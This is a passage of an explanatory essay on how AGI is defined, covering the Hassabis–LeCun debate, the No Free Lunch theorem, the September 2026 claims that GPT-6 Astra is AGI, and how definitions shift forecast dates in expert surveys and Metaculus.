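Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found the limits of Carlsen's play less striking than the fact that people invented chess and jumbo jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

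Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because they think people have neither. Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense covers every computable task, given enough time and resources. People have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

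The paper makes the better argument about Turing machines. A cheap home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it intelligent. Hassabis's point about jumbo jets is much stronger. The paper holds that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but people didn't evolve to design aircraft. If that range is wide enough to include aircraft design, calling people "specialized" doesn't rule out much that an engineer would want from an AGI.

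### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no system can be good at everything. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible functions from one finite set to another, if each function counts equally.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher finds her first prize in the first box she opens in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third in one, and the remaining arrangement has no prizes. These numbers are the same whatever order she chooses, because what she finds in one box gives her no information about the others. But if someone always hides one prize and never uses the left-hand box, a searcher who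 skips that box does better.

Wolpert proved a related theorem about learning from examples, which says that all learners are right about unseen examples 50% of the time when averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two groups.

Whether this matters in practice depends on whether real problems look like a random draw from all possible ones. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. If the set included a map of today's temperatures in French towns, it would also have to include every map made by shuffling those temperatures among the towns, each as likely as the real one. Most shuffled maps are less likely, because neighboring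 towns usually have similar temperatures. Igel and Toussaint think that practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a similar argument about data. At most 1 in 512 random strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real data usually compresses well because it contains patterns. They also turned tables of airline delays and ad clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can handle many kinds of problems.

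The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a broadly capable system in a world with patterns. It also doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight instead of counting all environments equally.

It also weakens the claim that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Ten yes-or-no facts about a mushroom allow 1,024 combinations, and the number of possible rules for which combinations are poisonous has 309 digits. Almost all of these rules lack a pattern, so neither a person nor a machine could learn them from a few examples. Problems with a pattern that people can't use, such as navigating by echoes as bats do, are better evidence of human specialization.

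Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them. This argument isn't decisive, because tasks can have something in common. Someone who learns arithmetic can use it for baking, carpentry and taxes, and Physical Intelligence's household robot got worse at housework when its developers left out data from other kinds of robots. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but add that unrelated ones can interfere.

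A specialist may still outperform a generalist at a particular task. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and its slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but only experiments can show how much a specialist gains. Wolpert himself warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that knowing the world has structure isn't enough to determine which algorithm to use. Under the paper's view, one system could also contain many specialists, and a customer might not be able to tell such a system from a generalist.

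### Who decides which tasks are important

SAI has to learn tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", a condition meant to exclude endless useless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define utility, but they mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities and say the choice makes little difference to their argument.

What would count as SAI depends heavily on how we judge which tasks are important. Suppose a system can learn to design new perfumes but can't learn to find treatments for a disease that affects a few thousand poor farmers. It might pass if we judged importance by economic value. A public vote might put the disease first, in which case the system would fail. Using economic value would also give SAI the same problem with prices as OpenAI's definition.

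The paper isn't consistent about human tasks either. Its abstract requires SAI to exceed people at anything "important" they can do, but the formal definition covers any task. Whistling, for example, counts under the formal definition but probably not under the abstract. Taken literally, the formal definition is also impossible to satisfy, because many people play tic-tac-toe perfectly and nothing can exceed them. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix that.

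### A definition without a test

Goldfeder and colleagues say that speed of adaptation makes their definition assessable, but they don't provide a test. A tester would need to know which tasks to use, what the system may know beforehand, how well it has to perform, and how to measure speed. Suppose one system learns to sort parcels in an hour from a million simulated attempts, and another takes a week but needs only ten attempts. The first takes less time, but the second is more sample-efficient. Faster chips would reduce the first system's time even if its way of learning stayed the same.

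The paper criticizes definitions based on performance because testers would never finish listing the tasks. Testing how fast a system learns has the same problem, since nobody can try every new task. In both cases testers have to choose a sample and hope it represents the rest. OpenAI at least has GDPval as a partial test of its definition. SAI has no comparable test, so by the paper's own standard it can't yet be assessed. ARC-AGI-3 could supply part of one if the human baseline were replaced with the number of moves another AI system takes.

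In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun also suggests a stricter standard than quick learning: real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without any prior training.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring adaptability by counting the settings people must choose for each new task. If an engineer must pick the size of a network and how fast it learns, the count is two, and a fully adaptive system would need none. The count is easy to make but doesn't measure how quickly a system adapts. The paper concedes that developers could cheat by permanently fixing the settings during training.

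### Wang's limited resources and Bennett's scientist

Pei Wang, as Bennett summarizes him, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, such as when an emergency room doctor has three minutes and half of the patient's history. By contrast, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, can consider every possible future before it acts. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, draws tentative conclusions from incomplete evidence and revises them as more arrives. Wang reports that critics find this approach vague because nobody has fully formalized it.

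Michael Timothy Bennett calls a system AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" has to plan useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. It must also learn from little data and use little energy. Bennett judges the whole system, including its body and surroundings, because the same program can succeed on one machine and fail on another.

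By Bennett's rule, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it often leaves two systems unranked. If a system can do a thousand things that a scientist can't, but she can do one thing that it can't, the rule ranks neither above the other. Bennett also keeps a human standard, though he uses a scientist, which is a more demanding standard than an ordinary adult.

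### What these definitions would accept

A program with no body, sight or language could score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence by quickly finding patterns in whatever environment it was placed in. They set no minimum score for AGI, but the program would not meet a definition that requires human-like learning across movement, vision, language and logic.

SAI could include a system that became better than every surgeon overnight by learning from a billion simulated operations. Goldfeder and colleagues explicitly welcome large-scale learning through simulation. Someone who requires human-like learning would object that a trainee surgeon needs far fewer operations.

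Wang could accept a system that is worse than a child at most things, as long as it keeps adapting with limited time and knowledge. Bennett's scientist could be a machine on the seabed that runs its own experiments on the creatures around it and never learns to recognize a human face.

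## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within a week OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here. People have since argued less about Astra's scores than about what they mean, so the episode is useful for comparing the rival definitions on one system.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic. He was more careful about Astra itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he thought people might later see it as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "reasonable" to name Astra the first AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he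 left everyone else to decide whether it qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On September 7, Jensen Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Neither man specified a definition of AGI or a test for it.

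Both had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reports that Brockman thought OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI and expected a system able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts September's announcement as Huang's second such claim of 2026.

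Brockman's earlier standard can at least be checked. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across several applications. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that Astra needed about 40 minutes for each OSWorld task, down from 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is clear progress, but a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer should score well above 41.4% on AutomationBench, unless its workflows are much harder than ordinary office work.

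### No formal declaration since

OpenAI's launch materials don't claim that Astra is AGI, as Business Standard points out. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, according to Information Age.

On November 30, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and Brockman about limits on superintelligence. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they want AI labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass certain levels of capability. Those levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. None of the reported proposals depends on whether a model counts as AGI. The next day, Altman said in a speech that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows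 of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). News coverage of the essay and the speech mentions no formal declaration of AGI, and Huang doesn't seem to have offered a new definition either.

### Astra against each definition

On September 10 the AGI Society, an organization of AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted. For some of the tests, including Turing's, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, a Spanish-language report, describes the society's cautious conclusion that the public evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI. It adds that Astra doesn't necessarily lack an ability just because it hasn't been tested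 for it.

In this table, "untested" means that no direct result for Astra has turned up. It doesn't mean that Astra failed.

| Definition or test | Evidence available for Astra | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks; 41.4% on business workflows | Not shown | A comparison with professionals across most kinds of work |
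| Learning new tasks (Chollet) | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3 | Passes that test; AGI not shown | Skills that take weeks to learn, or that need language or movement |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No score; 53.6% on a separate test of images that people understand at a glance | Untested | Scores on all ten, especially long-term memory |
| Ten faculties (Google DeepMind) | No profile | Untested | The remaining tests and a large human sample |
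| Motor skill (the coffee test) | A comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 on robot control | Untested | A trial in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Fast adaptation (LeCun's SAI) | ARC-AGI-3, at most | Untested | An agreed test |
| Conversation (Turing's imitation game) | Results from earlier GPT models | Untested | A trial with Astra itself |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Partial evidence on a few | Untested as a set | Success on at least eight |

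OpenAI published no GDPval score at the launch, but the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked considerably lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A ranking only compares models with one another, so it can't show whether Astra outperforms professionals, but it makes it harder to argue that Astra crossed a threshold in paid work that Sol had not.

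Whether Astra learns in the sense AGI requires depends partly on how long the learning has to last. Diario TI reports that two analysts at the research firm Forrester rate Astra as an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. They concede that what it learns lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Brockman said in the Stratechery interview that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes is a detail, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to them. But written notes can go out of date, and Brockman said that some instructions OpenAI had painstakingly written for earlier models now make Astra perform worse.

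Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if an eight-year-old couldn't beat Astra at something trivial. He is probably right. Astra did far worse than adults on the test of images that people understand at a glance, and some of those questions seem easy enough for an eight-year-old. A single weakness like this would rule out AGI under an ability-profile definition that allows no gaps, but it would matter less to an employer who needs contracts checked.

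### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, the longstanding critic of language models, answered Huang by pointing to a list of tasks, according to the AGI Society. He had drawn it up in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of the ten, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks are:

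- follow a new film and summarize it without inventing anything
- answer questions about the characters and plot of a new novel
- write short biographies without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
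- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the video-game task, though commercial games are longer and more varied. Success on the biographies and legal briefs depends on whether Astra makes things up. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal tests, compared with 12.2% for Sol. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on a different test. Astra did better than Sol on both, but the results are so far apart that a lawyer can't use either to predict how often a brief will cite a case that doesn't exist. OpenAI changed its published figure for Astra from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back.

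The list is an odd test of human-level intelligence, because most adults could do only the first four tasks. A system could match an ordinary person at everything and still fail. None of the tasks requires a body, so a system could also pass without being able to do simple physical tasks, such as carrying a cup of tea. Passing would still be impressive evidence of generality, because the tasks include writing screenplays and checking proofs, which require largely unrelated skills.

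### The mathematics that wasn't Astra's

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The news made the claims about AGI seem more plausible, but according to the AGI Society's report, the proof came from an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable than Astra. Astra formalized and verified the proof, and outside mathematicians still had to examine the result.

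Converting a long proof into a form that a computer can check is hard, and it is the last task on Marcus and Brundage's list. They require a system that can do this for arbitrary proofs, so success with one would be only a start. The other model made the discovery. When two systems each do part of what a person can do, that doesn't show that either has general intelligence.

Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

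### Claims that AGI came earlier

Astra may also not be the first AGI. In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the time were the first AGIs. They compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. The models could likewise discuss almost any topic and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

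Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. In Musser's article, he distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a machine a much wider range of abilities, because predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. Musser notes that people's other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since a brain injury can take away speech and spare them. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in a language model.

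He is right that generality and skill are different, and a beginner at everything is more general than a chess program. But his claim about language has held up better for reasoning than for vision. Language models have become excellent at mathematics, yet in 2026 they still missed visual details that people catch at a glance. If AGI did arrive in 2023, people learned very little from its arrival about which jobs software could do, which is what many of them want to know when they ask about AGI.

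In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They said general intelligence requires a wide range of abilities and reasonable depth in them, but not perfection, since no person can do everything. Part of their evidence was a Turing test in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

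The philosopher Edward Feser objected that Chen and his colleagues never seriously defined intelligence. His main argument, quoted in the blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, is that the Turing test shows only what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent, and can't separate real intelligence from a clever simulation. They would answer that people also judge one another's intelligence only by behavior. Feser's argument would apply equally to a machine that passed every test ever devised, so it offers a reason to deny that any program is intelligent but no way to tell a good program from a bad one. It therefore doesn't count against definitions such as OpenAI's, which concern only what a system can do.

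The same post criticizes Sequoia, an investment firm that announced around then that AGI had arrived and defined it as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia's example was an AI agent that spent 31 minutes looking for a suitable person to hire. The post replies that even a line drawn through points on a graph can predict values that aren't among those points, and nobody calls the line intelligent. An AI agent does far more than that, but Sequoia's definition doesn't specify how much figuring out is enough.

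Marcus's objection is easier to test. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he argued that language models imitate people and often go wrong when a problem differs from their training. One of his examples was a model that couldn't label the parts of an elephant. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against his general claim, although the games are simple and Astra may have practiced on similar ones. Marcus also thinks that different parts of a mind work in different ways, so a system that only predicts sequences won't be enough for AGI.

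Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint isn't really an objection to calling it AGI, since a human-level system doesn't have to exceed Goertzel. It does have to be able to do everything he can, and he doesn't think Astra can.

### One claim, several verdicts

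Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, put a single claim of arrival through several families of definitions. The claim was that today's generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The paper groups definitions by what they count as an achievement:

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
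| Performance on tasks | Could be certified |
| Position on a scale of capabilities, such as Google DeepMind's levels | Not certified |
| A profile of mental abilities | Not certified |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not certified |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is too unclear | No yes-or-no verdict |

The claim owes some of its appeal to its wording. Hendrycks and colleagues also use "a well-educated adult" as their standard, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. The claim keeps this impressive comparison but applies it only to "many" tasks, which is a much easier standard to meet.

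Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and applied them to the claim without a second scorer, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise. Someone who sorted the definitions differently might reach different verdicts. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's later results would make the verdict on learning harder to defend, though they wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

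According to the paper, better AI is unlikely to end the disagreement by itself, because the definitions reflect different values. That is probably true of a system like Astra, which is strong in some areas and weak or untested in others. The argument is less convincing for a system that did most jobs, learned new ones as fast as people and had no weak abilities. Feser might still deny that such a system was intelligent, but it would meet most of the other definitions.

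### Who gains from each definition

OpenAI benefits from a definition of AGI that Astra meets. Information Age reports that the company, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh argued that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Declaring AGI is also simpler now that no contract with Microsoft depends on it. But Siegler warned in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that such announcements could feed the public backlash against AI. Altman's view that the term is irrelevant also suits the company, since nobody can hold OpenAI to a meaningless threshold.

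Nvidia gains when AI companies buy more chips. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 are on the way. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* suggests that Huang's celebration was mainly a sales pitch. Sequoia, which has the loosest definition of AGI, has invested in OpenAI.

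Skeptics have interests too. Goertzel's foundation is developing its own route to AGI, and LeCun has founded a company to build world models, so both would gain if investors decided that language models weren't enough. Marcus has argued for decades for systems that combine several methods, and his reputation depends partly on being right. The ARC Prize Foundation has more reason to exist while no one has built AGI, but it also takes money from labs that would like good scores.

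None of this shows that anyone's definition is wrong. Aguilera Briones compares the problem to a safety standard written by the company that has to follow it, which may be sound but which outsiders have good reason to check. Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, and who can verify or change it. OpenAI's charter does badly on these questions because OpenAI wrote the definition, profits from meeting it, and no longer has to submit a declaration to an independent panel. ARC-AGI-3 does better because the foundation tests other organizations' models, although the foundation can also decide what the next test will be.

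Marcus and Brundage's list has a different safeguard. They expected opposite results and agreed on the tasks and the deadline in advance, so neither could easily choose tasks that favored his own side. They may still disagree about whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

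## How the definition moves the forecast date

People who define AGI differently can disagree about when it will arrive, as well as about whether Astra is AGI. Surveys and forecasting sites that ask similar people about more than one definition give the better evidence of how much the definition matters. Comparing one forecaster with another doesn't show this, because forecasters also differ in what they know and expect.

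### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the October 2023 results from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned respondents to forecast either "high-level machine intelligence" or "full automation of labor". The first arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury. They also had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so a job counts as automatable even if every employer still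 prefers a person.

The researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, because a job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job too.

Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, differences between the two groups of researchers can't plausibly explain a gap of 69 years. The gap may come partly from what people had in mind when they answered. Before forecasting all occupations, researchers estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems hard to automate, such as nursery teaching, will probably give a later date than someone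 who has read only the words "every task".

The forecast date also depends on the form of the question. Some researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, while others gave the chance for a particular number of years ahead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such changes can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

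The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates, which continue the earlier trend:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

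The gap has almost halved in two years but is still 56 years. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why it is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and questions contribute.

There are reasons to be cautious about these dates. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 of those replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found the addresses. Everyone also answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

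In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, which moved the forecast date from about 2061 to about 2042. These results don't fit well with the claim that experts always place AGI about 20 years away, which people sometimes use to dismiss such surveys. Sarma and colleagues mention this pattern and say that the evidence for it comes from a small dataset.

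AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey data by combining the answers about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If the two questions describe one event, this wide range is a less misleading summary than either 2047 or 2116, because each of those years reflects the wording of a question as much as the experts' opinion.

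### A Ferrari and a hundred hours of Montezuma's Revenge

Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts and the site publishes a combined estimate, avoids vague definitions by listing things that a system must do. One of its questions is about the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former Turing test contest
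- score at least 90% on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the system must work out what "it" means
- beat 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, by looking at pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

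The question about the first "general" AI has a different list:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send images and sound as well as text
- control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people
- average at least 90% on an exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt

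On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's question list showed a median forecast of August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900. Both medians predate GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters seem to expect the longer conversation, the robot and the two exams together to add about four years.

The exams probably add little, since good models already do well on similar tests. The robot task requires much more because it combines visual and motor intelligence. The robot must read a diagram, pick up small parts and fit them together, which may take hours. Even so, the four-year delay is small compared with the gaps in the AI Impacts surveys.

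Only the question with the earlier date limits practice, although a learning requirement might be expected to produce a later date. It allows 100 hours of practice on Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's DQN trained on the Atari game Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours, and would have broken the limit if it had needed as long for Montezuma's Revenge. The general AI question has no such limit, so a company could train its robot on a million simulated model cars. The two lists differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the practice limits.

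These conditions make the forecasts easier to check but can make the date depend on technicalities. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could get every question right and still fail to qualify. A developer would gain nothing commercially by following the rule. Both questions also require a public announcement, so the forecast includes the time it takes somebody to run the tests.

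Sarma and colleagues think such lists generally make forecasts earlier, because a checkable set of tasks is narrower than the idea of AGI it stands for. They report that Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The October 2032 figure is only slightly earlier, so most of the change happened before this year.

### A panel that predicts its own opinion

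*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and what effects it will have.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported that the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of that, or 40%.

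The panel's definition doesn't require a robot, because it covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. But AI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every one of them. A system could be the best lawyer, programmer and accountant in the world and still not meet the definition because it was only as good as an average psychotherapist.

The panel's date is 18 years later than Metaculus's, even though Metaculus's definition requires a robot. The difference in definitions may account for much of the gap, since "every occupation" is a far longer list than four tests. But economists, like those on the panel, may also expect slower progress than Metaculus users, who enjoy forecasting technology. We can't tell how much each cause contributes without asking both groups both questions.

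Unusually, the panel's members predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which lets the institute settle the forecast without designing a test. But a skeptical expert must then predict the opinions of other experts, including experts she thinks are wrong.

An earlier question from the panel shows how confusing this can be. Members predicted which scenario (slow, moderate or rapid progress) their fellow members would choose to describe AI in 2030. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the institute had reported these predictions as the probability of each scenario. The institute then changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

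The average share of panelists predicted to choose a scenario is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. Suppose every expert is certain that 23 panelists out of 100 will choose the rapid scenario and 77 will choose something slower. The average prediction is 23%, but no expert thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", so the readers were right to want the correction. For AGI, the institute instead gives the probability that most panelists will agree, though this is still a forecast of what people will say.

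### What the well-known forecasters are dating

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts separate dates for several AI milestones. One is the "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. Another is an AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as a further step, where AI is much better than the best people at those tasks. A newspaper could call any of these milestones "AGI" and report the wrong year for it.

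Kokotajlo and the other forecasters in this table have been fairly specific about their dates, though less so about their definitions:

| Forecaster | What the date is for | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone on a computer for weeks | Possibly within one to two years | January 2026 |
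| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | 50% by the end of 2029 | August 2025 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks that people typically can | 50% by 2028 | Held for many years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 | June 2025 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any office job as easily as a person does | 50% by 2032 | June 2025 |
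| François Chollet | AGI | About five years away | August 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | AI that can do any economically valuable task, in practice leaving out physical work | About a decade away | October 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI built on world models | Years away, perhaps a decade | October 2024 |
| Gary Marcus | Success on at least three of five tasks, one of them cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not by the end of 2029 | May 2022 |

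Some of these dates are compatible. Patel expects AI to do the taxes four years before it can learn any office job. His two forecasts are the clearest example here of a definition moving the date, because he made both on the same day with the same information and changed only the event.

Other people in the table, including Amodei and Marcus, disagree about more than the definition. Amodei's powerful AI needs no body, and one of Marcus's five tasks is cooking, but his other four, such as explaining a film and writing bug-free code, don't require a body either. Those four are also on his later list with Brundage. An AI with the abilities Amodei describes could probably do at least three of them. If it arrived in 2028, Marcus would be wrong about 2029, even if no robot could cook.

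Amodei and Karpathy disagree more than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different things. Amodei describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which is more capable than one that can do ordinary office jobs, as Karpathy describes. If they used the same definition, Amodei would presumably give an even earlier date or Karpathy an even later one.

Forecasters also change their minds. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. In December, his group's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The following August, the group said its timelines were slightly shorter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is extremely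 fast progress caused by AI improving AI research, so the 2027 date isn't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's earlier dates for AGI.

### Four abilities at once

Adding requirements to a definition can delay the forecast even if each requirement looks reasonably close. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2035 in each of four abilities: movement, vision, language and logic. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them arrive by 2035 is

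0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

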